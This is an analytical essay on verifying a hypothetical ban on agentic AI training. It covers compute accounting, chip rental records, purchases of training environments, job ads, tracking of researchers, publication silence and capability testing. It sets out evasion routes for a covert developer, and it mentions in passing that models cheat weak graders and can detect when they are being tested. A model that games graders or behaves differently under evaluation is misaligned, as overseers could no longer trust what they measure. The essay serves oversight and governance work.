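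The coding firm could therefore declare most of its secret training as "answering customers' requests". An inspector could compare the declared hours with customers' invoices, or with internet traffic, since simulated tasks do not have to come from outside the firm. But free users and the firm's own programmers use the assistant without paying, so an honest firm would also have hours without invoices.

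*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors physically limit how much data can flow in and out of a small group of chips, for example 128, so that the group could still answer text requests but could not efficiently join a large training run. This would probably work less well against agentic training, because so much of that training resembles the permitted work of answering requests.

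There are few public figures on how much computing power goes into reinforcement learning. The Information reported in 2025 that xAI had used 10 times as much computing power on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. This shows how quickly use of the method was growing, but not what share of xAI's total computing power it took up, or how much went to agentic tasks rather than exercises such as mathematics problems.

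Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between serving users and research and development. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than to the final training of models. Agentic training would be easy to hide among experiments, since many of them fail and lead to no product that an inspector could compare with the computing hours used. Even though OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity, Epoch's estimate of its total computing capacity at the end of 2025 still ranges from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents.

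Measuring capacity in H100-equivalents can also mislead, because the unit reflects only how many operations a chip can perform per second, while running an agent also depends on memory and on communication between chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in operations had grown only 2.6-fold. Accounts in H100-equivalents would therefore increasingly understate how many practice attempts are possible with the capacity left over after declared work.

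Reconciliation is least useful for finding early research. In Barnett's study, which Scher cites, about half of the innovations needed fewer than eight H100s. Eight chips running all year use about 70,000 chip-hours, or less than 0.1% of the coding firm's capacity. Some rules would still require detecting computing use that small. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found one that sets a numerical limit on further training of an existing model, at 10²³ operations. Eight H100s running at 40% of full speed could reach that limit in about a year.

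### Who is renting the chips

A developer can also run agents on chips that it doesn't own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, so a register of owners would list those chips under companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Rental records would be more useful to an investigator because they show who paid, for how many chips and for how long. But like electricity records, they are hard to get without legal powers or the state's cooperation.

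Cloud companies already collect names, billing addresses and payment details, but the customer on the contract may not be the user. These companies also rent capacity from one another and resell it, so three or four companies can legitimately stand between a chip's owner and the people using it. Microsoft, for instance, rents some of its chips from neoclouds and rents them out to its own customers.

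A case in Malaysia shows how renting chips through a subsidiary can complicate an investigation. Fortune (2025) reported in June that the Malaysian government was checking a report that Chinese engineers had flown in with hard drives full of data to build AI models on rented Nvidia chips. According to Tom's Hardware, the engineers' company had previously signed the rental agreement through a subsidiary registered in Singapore. An identity check that stopped at the name on the contract would therefore have found a Singaporean company. The arrangement was not necessarily illegal, because US export controls generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips abroad, with some restrictions.

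A developer might also divide a large job among several accounts or cloud companies, so that no single part is big enough to require a report. Banks face the same problem when customers split up large cash deposits. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) propose that cloud companies identify which jobs could be training, link those that belong to the same customer and add them up. If the total is large enough, an inspector would examine the jobs more closely. The method accepts false alarms to miss fewer real cases.

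Seferis and Fist conclude that this is probably feasible, but their argument is theoretical and they did not test the method on real cloud records. They assume that fewer than ten companies can host the largest training runs, and that these companies know who their customers are and share reports with one another or a regulator. Such reporting is only partly in place.

The assumption about the number of companies is reasonable for the largest models, since Epoch AI estimates that five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. It is less safe for a 10,000-chip program, which could rent from one of the dozens of neoclouds. Seferis and Fist designed the method to catch developers training a leading model from scratch, but the coding firm already has a model. The extra training that turns it into an agent might be too small to trigger an inspection.

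## Purchases of training environments and task data

Agentic training requires hundreds or thousands of practice tasks as well as chips. Developers often buy these tasks from another company, which then has a contract, an invoice and a list of the people who wrote the tasks. The purchase can also show what the training is for, which chip counts and power meters can't.

### One task in a copied spreadsheet

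Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in this industry for Epoch AI, distinguish the environment from the tasks a model attempts in it. Each task consists of a written instruction and a grader, usually a program, that scores the result.

One of their examples is a copy of Excel in which the model has to build a table of revenue by region from raw data. Training on that task might go as follows.

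1. Attempt. The model reads the sheet, chooses an action such as selecting some cells, sees what happens and chooses another, until it submits a table.
2. Score. The grader compares the table with a reference solution and gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else.
3. Repetition. The model starts again from the same sheet, perhaps 64 times in all. Its choices are partly random, so the attempts differ.
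4. Weight update. The training program adjusts the model's weights, or parameters, so that the actions in successful attempts become more likely.

In a simplified form of one common method, the size of the adjustment depends on this difference:

credit for an attempt = its score − the average score of all attempts at the task

If 16 of the 64 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success gets a credit of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all the attempts succeed or all of them fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing.

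Buyers therefore want tasks that the model can only sometimes do. Several interviewees asked for at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one said that a developer might discard a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. As the model improves, the developer needs harder tasks. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) describes AI companies returning to their vendors repeatedly to fill gaps in what a model can do. An investigator should probably pay more attention to a series of orders for increasingly difficult tasks than to one large order, which might only be a test.

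### Prices and the size of the market

Barber and Denain spoke with nine people and got written answers from nine more, who worked at environment startups, leading AI companies and newer developers. The sample was small and anonymous, and sellers have a reason to exaggerate demand, so the prices are best read as rough ranges.

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, and in rare cases $20,000 |
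| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Contract with a vendor | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

Chinese prices are similar. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) gives 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of a user's actions and around 10,000 yuan for a complete piece of office work.

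In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Vendors have grown quickly since then. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarizes a financial document from Mercor, a large vendor that recruits professionals to write tasks and judge answers. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, and about 91% of that revenue came from developers of AI models. By June its revenue was running at $2 billion a year. In July it bought Deeptune, a startup that designs environments. It has since raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*.

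Mercor's revenue includes other kinds of training data, and none of these reports gives a total for environments alone. Estimates for China are even less certain. Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese AI companies spend about $500 million a year with American data vendors. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* attributes the figure to two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) puts China's core budget for advanced data at no more than about 2 billion yuan, or roughly $300 million. The two estimates may count different things, and an investigator couldn't use either to tell whether a particular company was buying too much.

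### An order of 10,000 tasks

Suppose the coding firm buys 10,000 tasks at $1,000 each, for $10 million. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, an environment company, that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each task during training. At that rate, computing adds $24 million, for a total of $34 million. If the vendor charged separately for environments and each one held 300 tasks, the firm would need about 33, which would cost $0.7 million in total for simple website copies or $10 million for elaborate ones.

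These sums would be easy to miss in a large developer's accounts. $24 million is about 0.13% of OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on research computing, which is around $19 billion. The $10 million for tasks is 1% of the environment budget that Anthropic reportedly discussed. A financial auditor checks whether the accounts give investors a fair picture, and would have little reason to question a payment of that size to a well-known supplier. An auditor looking for agentic training could ask to see every payment to data vendors, and would be unlikely to overlook $10 million.

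The coding firm is much smaller, so the spending would stand out more there. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, $24 million buys 8 million chip-hours, equal to the whole unexplained remainder in the earlier example.

The order would stand out even more in a small vendor's accounts. One researcher told Barber and Denain of contracts worth $300,000 to $500,000, so a $10 million customer would be exceptional for a vendor with contracts of that size. At Mercor, $10 million would be about 1.6% of half a year's revenue.

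A useful order can also be far smaller. In September 2026 Mercor described training a version of Alibaba's Qwen model on 1,928 tasks that its specialists had prepared. The model's success rate on a separate benchmark of 480 tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. At the prices above, the tasks would cost about $1.9 million and the computing $4.6 million. The model still failed nearly three-quarters of the benchmark tasks, so this would not produce a general agent, but a firm could improve its agent in one field for a few million dollars at a time.

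### Telling agent training from other purchases

The contents of an order are better evidence than its price.

| Contents of the order | How strongly it points to agents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Long tasks across several linked applications | Strongly | The model has to keep a goal in view and choose its own next steps |
| Finding its way around office software or websites | Moderately | A tool that fills in one form on request needs some of this too |
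| Single bug fixes that a test can check | Weakly | The licensed assistant does exactly this |
| Mathematics problems | Hardly at all | The model usually has no software to operate |
| A benchmark of a few hundred tasks | Hardly at all | Honest developers also test their models |

Vendors build copies of products such as Slack, Salesforce and Gmail, and can combine these copies in longer tasks. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, describes a software task that links Slack, a browser and a code editor. Partway through, the model receives a Slack message asking for a new feature. A firm would probably have little reason to buy thousands of such tasks for an assistant that only suggests repairs to one function.

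Vendors have also begun to buy the internal records of whole companies. Mercor has been looking for startups that closed or were sold, and wants their code, Slack messages, emails, shared files and recorded video meetings, according to Sina's *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据，报价高达数十万美元* (2026). Offers reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. These records show how a job passes between people and programs over weeks, which would make them valuable for training agents. They could also help a developer improve a tool that searches or summarizes email.

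An invoice may not be detailed enough to distinguish these uses. The data vendor Turing built an environment called Calendar Gym, in which a model schedules meetings and can see only part of other people's calendars. Models succeeded about 90% of the time when the instruction named the exact calendar, but only about 40% when it described the calendar in ordinary language, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026). The software was the same, but the vaguer instruction left the model more to work out. An inspector would therefore need the task files, including the instructions, the permitted actions and any limit on the number of steps.

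Testing is the most plausible innocent explanation for many orders. An employee of an environment startup told Barber and Denain that requests for reinforcement learning outnumbered requests for benchmarks by "perhaps 10-20x". At that ratio, 91% to 95% of these requests would be for training. But this was one person's guess about an open market in which agentic training is legal. The ratio could be badly wrong under a ban, because honest developers would stop buying tasks to train agents but might buy more tests to prove that their tools had not become agents.

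The buyer can also change how it uses an environment after the sale. In *Environments and Training Data for RL Gyms*, iMerit offers the same package for benchmarking and for training. When Barber and Denain asked a founder how customers divided their use between two kinds of training, the founder replied, "I think that would be pretty hard to answer."

### Training an agent without an order

A developer can avoid vendors by building its own environments. One founder reported "substantially more in-housing", partly because developers want to avoid paying the vendor's margin and keep their training priorities confidential. The coding firm would find this easier than most developers, since it already employs programmers and may have records of how its customers use the assistant. It could turn old software projects into tasks and hire a few more engineers to check them.

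Companies that build in-house may still use outsiders for some of the work. Alibaba and ByteDance pay teachers, engineers, lawyers and other professionals 100 to 500 yuan per task through their own platforms, Siriser and Xpert, according to Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026). Some tasks involve assigning work to a software agent, so the people doing them could tell an investigator a lot.

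Buying habits also differ between countries and change quickly. tomwong001's *The data industry is still immature* reports that Chinese developers usually preferred to build environments themselves because the ones on sale were poor. But Huxiu's *中国AI最有权力的数据掌舵人* (2026) describes Chinese companies moving from internal data to outside purchases and synthetic data, with ByteDance buying on a large scale. An investigator would need to know whether a company normally bought tasks before treating an absence of purchases as reassuring.

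Free environments leave even less evidence. OpenEnv is a public standard for packaging an environment so that other developers can run it, and the AI company Prime Intellect hosts a public collection of environments. A covert program could download these, as students and honest companies do, and run them on its own machines.

Developers can also generate tasks by computer. *Environments for intelligence that adapts*, from the startup E.env, describes programs that produce trading tasks from real market data, so a person doesn't need to write each one. A developer with a strong model could have it invent tasks and draft the graders. The developer would then spend much less on vendors and more on computing.

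Poor quality may limit these alternatives. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many copied websites are too buggy to be useful. Models also find ways to cheat a weak grader, for example by looking up the solution, and fixing that takes many rounds of checking. So a program that avoided outside help might train a worse agent or take longer. Nobody seems to have measured the size of either effect.

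A developer could also split the work. According to seanzcai's *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, some AI companies keep the environment to themselves and ask vendors only for examples of reasoning made to their specification. The vendor then sees only a fragment of the project.

### Who holds the records

Vendors have the best evidence because they keep contracts, task files and correspondence about what the customer's model still can't do. They may also learn about agents early. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor describes its first big project as work on "deep research", which it considers the first prominent agent trained by reinforcement learning.

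The market is concentrated enough for a regulator to cover much of it. Dagher cites an industry count in which four American companies have more than 75% of sales, and says vendors serve only a few well-known customers. A small vendor abroad would be harder to reach. Subcontracting also weakens the evidence. Huxiu describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through several layers of subcontractors, until the price was 1.5 to 3 yuan per item and about 95% of the data was padding. The workers at the end of such a chain may not know who placed the order.

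Contractors know the tasks in detail but often know the customer only by a code name, if at all. Data on their computers can be better evidence than what they remember. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) reports at least seven lawsuits after a breach exposed contractors' data, including screenshots of their computers. An investigator with legal access to such screenshots could reconstruct the work.

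Payment companies can see who paid a vendor, how much and when. They can also see the vendor's payments to its contractors; Mercor spends about two-thirds of its revenue on these. They could see from a sudden increase in payments that a project had grown, but the project could be producing mathematics exercises or medical advice rather than tasks for agents.

The software companies whose products vendors copy probably know the least. A copied version of Slack runs on the developer's computers, so Slack's owner has no log of the training. The owner might notice someone studying the real product in unusual detail, but competitors and ordinary testers do that too. Software companies that work directly with AI developers, as Shopify and Stripe do with OpenAI, would know much more, since they may help build the environments.

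### What leaks and reporters have revealed

Scale AI, another large vendor, accidentally exposed its customers' plans by leaving files about work for Meta, Google and xAI in documents that anyone could open. The files described at least ten xAI projects, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. One of them, "Project Xylophone", used 700 prompts to improve conversation on a wide range of topics. Meta's files included audio clips for training chatbots to speak expressively. An outsider could learn from the files what the companies wanted to improve, but little about agent development, because the projects described were about conversation and speech.

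An investigator reading a vendor's files could easily mistake the vendor's choices for its client's. For example, a spreadsheet that leaked after Surge AI left it in an open folder listed websites that workers should use or avoid while helping to train Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic said that Surge had made the document without Anthropic's involvement, according to beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used*.

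The largest known breach happened at Mercor in March 2026, after hackers planted malicious code in a software library it used. They took about four terabytes of data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the theft may have exposed how several AI companies select and label data and plan their training. Meta suspended its work with Mercor. An unconfirmed inventory by the blogger ajing (2026) lists 84 workspaces of tasks, scoring rules, model outputs and human evaluations. If the inventory is accurate, the files would contain almost everything an inspector could want from a vendor, but regulators can't rely on thefts to obtain such evidence.

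Journalists have found evidence of some purchases. In November 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk named nine data vendors in connection with work for Chinese AI companies. Data it reviewed indicated that Mercor sold software engineering environments to Alibaba. Forbes had earlier found messages suggesting that an Alibaba employee had made purchases, but could not identify what was bought. EconoTimes notes that the evidence varied among the nine vendors and does not establish that all of them sold environments.

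These sales were probably easier to trace than a covert program's purchases would be, because almost no law restricted them and the parties had less reason to hide them. Even so, some became public only after the training had finished. In January 2026, SemiAnalysis wrote that Surge's environments had greatly improved two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6, which were already available.

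Dagher proposes that the US government ban sales of custom training data and environments to listed Chinese developers. When selling to anyone else, vendors would have to establish who owns the customer and what the data will train, and they would be liable if they ignored obvious warning signs. Under existing law, people who report violations could receive 10% to 30% of the penalty. In *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, Hovde (2025) suggests that the Commerce Department's export control office monitor the industry.

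Both proposals are about competition with China, but a government that banned agents could require the same records. It could then ask why a firm with a license for a coding assistant had ordered 10,000 tasks in replicas of office software. Dagher's rule would not cover public environments or those a developer built itself.

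## Job advertisements, researcher movements and publications

A firm that builds its own training tasks avoids the vendors, but it still needs people who know how to do this work, and it has to describe the work to recruit them openly. Anthropic advertises on its website for a *Research Engineer, Universes* to join a team that trains models on "complex, difficult, long-horizon agentic tasks in ultra-realistic settings." The job pays $500,000 to $850,000 and involves building environments in which models learn to handle interruptions and keep track of long interactions. Another Anthropic ad, for a *Full Stack Software Engineer, Reinforcement Learning*, lists "automating software engineering end-to-end" among the goals of the company's reinforcement learning group.

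Anthropic develops agents legally and has no reason to hide these jobs. If the coding firm published the same ads, an inspector would have good reason to visit. A covert program would presumably word its ads more vaguely, so analysts look for patterns across many ads.

### Turning advertisements into evidence

The work has four steps.

1. Collect. Many companies publish their openings in a format that software can read. Anthropic has a public feed of this kind. Ads disappear when the company fills or withdraws the job, so the analyst needs regular copies. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of ads from Anthropic and OpenAI.
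2. Classify. The analyst sorts ads by the skills they require, because a title such as "software engineer" could cover almost anything.
3. Compare. The analyst checks whether the firm's declared work needs those skills.
4. Watch for change. A new kind of job, or a sudden increase in an old kind, may point to a new project.

Suppose the coding firm usually advertises two jobs in reinforcement learning, and the number rises to ten within six months. This alone is weak evidence, since the firm may be using reinforcement learning to improve its licensed assistant. An analyst should pay more attention if three of the ads list experience with tasks that run for hours across several applications, because developing an assistant that repairs single functions doesn't require that experience.

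In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) analyzed the openings at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March. From 15 OpenAI ads they inferred that the company was working on a portable device with a camera and its own AI chip. They also found several teams recruiting for agentic training or related methods, including one at Anthropic that builds RL environments and manages the vendors who supply them.

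They warn that the number of ads doesn't show the number of hires, because one ad can lead to ten hires or none. They also found ads most informative about entirely new products. With an existing product, it is hard to tell whether a new employee will maintain a feature or build something different. Ads are therefore less useful for monitoring the coding firm, whose secret agent extends a product it already sells.

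Job ads could also help satellite analysts decide where to look. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, found that DeepSeek was recruiting for a data center in Inner Mongolia. Of the ads in their sample that gave a location, 93% were for jobs in Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai, so an ad for a job in a remote region stands out.

### How well advertisements track technical work

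No formal study seems to have measured how accurately job ads reveal a company's technical direction. Wu and colleagues come closest, by comparing some of their inferences with financial reports. Most of MiniMax's sales-related ads were for marketing jobs, and about 70% of its revenue came from consumer products. Most of Z.ai's were for jobs selling to businesses, and 73.7% of its 2025 revenue came from running models on customers' own infrastructure. The ads matched the revenue well, but the comparison only tests whether ads reveal commercial strategy, which neither company was trying to hide.

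The same study suggests that job ads can fail to reveal technical work. Wu and colleagues found openings related to coding or coding agents at five of the six companies, including one at DeepSeek for an "Agent Harness R&D Engineer". (A harness is the software that lets a model use tools and take repeated steps.) They found none at MiniMax, although it had released M2, a model it promoted for coding and agents, in October 2025.

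A shortage of job ads can have several causes. Lindsay counted only seven research openings across OpenAI's ten named research teams in *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*. The teams might be full, the company might be recruiting privately, or it might have moved from research to products. Lindsay favors the last explanation because OpenAI had 31 openings in product engineering. A covert program would probably recruit privately, and private recruiting would look the same from outside as a full team.

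Job ads could also lead an analyst to think a project is growing when it is not. Bernard, in *Tech Workers Stung by Job Listings That Aren't Real*, describes employers who advertised jobs they were not filling.

Public information may also leave out the most useful evidence. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on using open sources to detect a loss of control over AI, lists hiring that departs from a company's stated plans as a possible indicator. But it concludes that some of the most important indicators, such as unusual use of computing, are visible only to people with privileged access.

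### Following the people

An investigator could also track specialists. How practical this is depends on how many there are, and estimates vary enormously with who counts as a specialist.

| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Researchers critical to the most advanced AI | Hundreds |
| Technical staff of the top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People relevant to developing the most advanced AI | Tens of thousands |
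| Attendees of top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| All software engineers and employees of AI chip companies | Tens of millions |

Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate. MIRI, where Scher works, has published a more optimistic argument based on the smallest group. Its author guesses that algorithms would improve at about a third of the current rate if the top 500 researchers stopped working on the most advanced AI, so inspectors could concentrate on those 500. The author calls these numbers gut estimates. They also concern the invention of new methods, while a firm that wants to turn an existing model into an agent can use many published methods and might need good engineers more than famous researchers.

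Suppose a covert program recruits 50 specialists, who then drop out of public view. If they all come from a group of 500, colleagues will notice, because one in ten has vanished. In a group of 30,000, only one in 600 has. If 2% of that larger group also disappear from public view each year for ordinary reasons, such as retirement, illness or a job at a bank, the investigator has 650 people to look into, 600 of them irrelevant.

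Several kinds of record could show such a disappearance:

- Professional profiles show changes of employer. An engineer who deletes a profile or lists an unnamed startup may be joining a secret project, but founders of ordinary companies do the same.
- Conference programs show who presents work and with whom. A researcher may also stay away because the employer cut the travel budget.
- Patents name inventors and their employers. El Gebaly, Schuler and colleagues (2014), in *Technical Publications As Indicators For Nuclear Fuel Cycle Declarable Activities*, call them an early indicator because inventors often file before publishing elsewhere. However, patent offices generally keep applications confidential for 18 months, and a covert program can choose not to file.
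- Visa applications tell a government who is hiring a foreign specialist. Anthropic, for example, offers to sponsor visas for the Universes job. Outsiders can't usually see these records, and a program that hires only citizens doesn't create any.

A group of co-authors who all disappear in the same month would be more suspicious than one person who does, though they may simply have started a company together.

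All of these methods work best on people who already have a public career. In the sample that Wu and colleagues studied, Chinese companies required an average of 1.6 years of experience for technical jobs, compared with 5.5 years at American companies. Excluding ads that state no requirement raises the Chinese average to 3.4 years. Nearly 20% of the Chinese engineering openings were for campus recruitment. A program staffed by recent graduates would take few known researchers out of public view.

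### What monitoring researchers would involve

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes tracking relevant experts to confirm that they are not working on covert projects. Scher describes how inspectors would interview researchers, perhaps with an official from their own country present to prevent misconduct. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the facilities they visit. Scher adds that intelligence agencies could intercept communications and look for payments that suggest secret hiring. At companies with the relevant expertise, inspectors could oversee monitoring software on work devices, and some researchers might have to work in secure rooms without their phones.

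Scher also suggests lie detectors as an extra check, while acknowledging that scientists have not established their reliability as a screening tool.

A small interview programme needs few inspectors, but expanding it would take many more. If each interview took one inspector a day, including preparation, interviewing 500 people twice a year would occupy about five inspectors. Interviewing 30,000 people as often would occupy about 270. If the interviews wrongly raised suspicions about 1% of the 30,000, inspectors would also have to investigate 300 innocent researchers.

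Such monitoring would intrude considerably on privacy. Scher warns that governments could misuse it for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) illustrates how easily someone could misuse workplace data. When the researchers asked for a product to covertly profile employees, the chatbot wrote a specification for estimating who might resign or file a complaint. It proposed using signs such as emptier calendars and less contact with other teams.

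An inspector looking for people who had moved to a secret project might want the same data. But a firm hiding such a project could use the data to identify employees about to report it, so badly designed monitoring might silence some of the best witnesses. Scher suggests having software analyze the data and pass only possible violations to a human inspector. This would be less intrusive, though researchers would still have to trust whoever controlled the software.

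### Flyorov and the missing papers

Researchers can reveal a program directly, by publishing descriptions of their work, or indirectly, by ceasing to publish. The best-known example of a program revealed indirectly is from the Second World War.

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without a neutron hitting them. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union, Flyorov kept urging colleagues to resume nuclear research. According to the Linda Hall Library, he searched the scientific journals in 1942 and found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on fission for two years. He concluded that these countries were working on a bomb, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to argue for a Soviet program.

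The silence was striking because physicists had previously competed to publish. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how the physicist Leo Szilard tried to stop them in early 1939, but failed when a French team refused to hold back its results. After war began in September, scientists in France, Germany and Britain withheld their work on fission, but Americans continued to publish. In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. Within weeks, the committee controlled what American physicists published on the subject.

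Flyorov was right that the United States had a secret project by 1942, but the silence began before any serious American effort to build a bomb. In spring 1940 the government's uranium committee was nearly inactive, and the physicists ran the censorship without government participation. If Flyorov had made the same search in late 1940, he might have inferred a large program that did not yet exist. German papers were missing too, but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* reports that when Soviet scientists, including Flyorov, investigated the German project in 1945, they found that it had not advanced very far. The missing papers were a sign of secrecy in both countries, but not of how much progress either had made.

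In September 1941, seven months before Flyorov's letter, a Soviet spy in London had already confirmed Britain's decision to build a bomb, according to a summary of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). A review of the same book in The New York Review of Books expresses doubt that the letter alone would have changed Soviet policy, and the museum says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it.

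### How nuclear inspectors read the literature

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) now reads scientific literature systematically, mainly for its content. Analysts look for research that doesn't fit the nuclear activities a state has declared. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that continuously collects material from the web, which analysts then review and label. Experts check the information before the agency combines it with inspection results.

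Analysts find scientific papers largely by searching for particular words, so they can miss work that uses different ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has tested software that ranks papers by relevance and sorts them by the stage of nuclear fuel production they concern. El Gebaly and colleagues at the IAEA also mapped who collaborated with whom, within a country and across borders. Such a map could show that a university group had begun working with a laboratory the state had not declared.

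An investigation in Egypt began when IAEA analysts noticed that current and former officials of Egypt's Atomic Energy Authority had published documents pointing to undeclared nuclear work. The agency raised the matter in September 2004 and then inspected the facilities. The documents led inspectors to materials, facilities and experiments that Egypt had failed to declare, but some dated from 15 to 40 years earlier, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA* (2005). The agency found no indication of a weapons program.

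Scher thinks the IAEA's practice could easily be adapted to AI research. It would probably work best against people who break a ban openly, for instance because they think the ban is wrong and want others to use their results. It might also expose a careless company whose engineers present a new training method at a conference. But the IAEA compares publications with declarations that states must make, and AI developers don't declare their agent research to any comparable body.

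### Silence in a secretive industry

Flyorov's reasoning depended on a sudden break with normal behavior, but leading AI companies already withhold a great deal. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, hardware or training method, citing competition and safety. Barber and Denain found that some developers also build their own RL environments, partly for secrecy.

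Suppose nine in ten covert programs stop publishing about agentic training, but eight in ten honest companies do too. An analyst who treated this as a warning sign would catch most covert programs but also wrongly suspect most honest companies.

A halt in publication might still be useful evidence in narrower cases. If a university group has published on agents every few months for years and suddenly stops, commercial secrecy is a less obvious explanation, at least until its members take jobs in industry. An analyst could also look for gaps within a company's output. For example, the coding firm might keep publishing on code search and bug detection but stop publishing on long tasks. However, the firm might have stopped because that work failed or because a competitor was copying it.

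A ban would make a lack of publications even less informative, because honest researchers would stop publishing on forbidden methods once they stopped working on them. Scher also considers requiring researchers to submit permitted but sensitive work for review before publication, which would delay some innocent papers and block others. An unexpected paper would then be much stronger evidence than a missing one.

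### When AI systems do the research

Personnel evidence can reveal a covert program only while the program needs many people. AI companies already use agents heavily in their own research. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. That rate can't last long, since it would mean a 4,096-fold increase in a year. The figure also doesn't measure how much research the agents complete. In a paper from earlier in 2026, Scher describes humans as still important to the process but expects the balance to shift substantially within several years.

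Job ads are not yet a clear measure of this change. In March 2026, research accounted for 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, but those shares were low partly because both companies were hiring so many salespeople. Over the previous year, sales-related jobs had risen from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI.

Suppose the coding firm's secret project would need 40 engineers today. If AI systems did three-quarters of the work, it would need ten, and the firm could probably transfer them from the assistant team without advertising any jobs. The project could become harder to detect as the agent improved, because the agent could replace more of the people who built it.

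Scher expects that once AI systems are good enough at research, a covert program will need only computing power. This is one reason the MIRI post argues for an agreement soon, while inspectors can still focus on a small number of human experts. Monitoring AI systems that do research would at least raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring human researchers. Inspectors could use software to read everything such a system writes, but only if they have already found the chips it runs on.

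## What released products reveal about how they were trained

An investigator who can't see a firm's staff or chips can still buy its product and test it. If a firm sells a coding assistant for fixing bugs but has secretly trained it to run whole projects, the version on sale may finish long jobs that a bug-fixing tool shouldn't be able to. Such tests are cheap, and anyone with an account can run them.

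### Comparing a score with the declared training

The investigator gives the product a set of long tasks, such as adding a feature to an unfamiliar code repository, and records how many it completes without help. Products whose training the investigator already knows about provide a trend, which shows what score to expect from a given amount of computing and a given kind of training. Then:

unexplained gain = measured score − score predicted from declared training and computing

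Suppose the firm's assistant finishes 55% of the tasks when the trend predicts 35%. The unexplained gain is 20 percentage points.

Scher proposes that outside evaluators look for unexplained gains to check compliance with a ban on research that improves the most capable AI. Under that ban, governments would restrict both computing and research, so models shouldn't improve, and any improvement would suggest that someone had made progress on at least one of the two. A ban on agents alone makes it harder to predict how much models should improve, because the coding firm could legally keep making its assistant better at fixing bugs. The investigator would have to estimate how much of that improvement carries over to long projects.

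Scher thinks the tests would be useful where inspectors can see little of the development. But researchers have no strong basis for predicting a model's abilities from what went into training it, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Scher therefore treats a surprising score only as a reason to investigate further.

A good prediction also needs a detailed declaration. *Avalon-M1* (2026) includes a list that suggests what one could look like. It covers 147 RL environments containing about 2.2 million tasks, sorted by economic sector. Software accounts for 4% of the tasks but a third of the environments. The training program picks an environment first and then a task within it, so software probably made up much more than 4% of the model's practice. An inspector who counted tasks might wrongly conclude that the model had hardly practiced software work. The mix also changed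 during training, because the program moved away from environments where the model had stopped improving and the developers added some environments late. An inspector would therefore need a log of what the model practiced as well as the list.

### Chance findings

Honest models also miss the trend, some because their developers are unusually good at ordinary training. Suppose these misses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points. The coding firm's gain of 20 points is then two standard deviations, and about 2.3% of honest models would do at least that well by luck. If an investigator tests 50 honest models:

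expected false alarms = 50 × 0.023 ≈ 1.1

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.977⁵⁰ ≈ 68%

So a score like the coding firm's would be unremarkable as the best of 50. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations cuts the chance of a false alarm to about 6.5%, but it also misses more real violations. If secret training added 20 points to an otherwise typical model's score, the model would exceed the lower threshold half the time and the higher one only 16% of the time.

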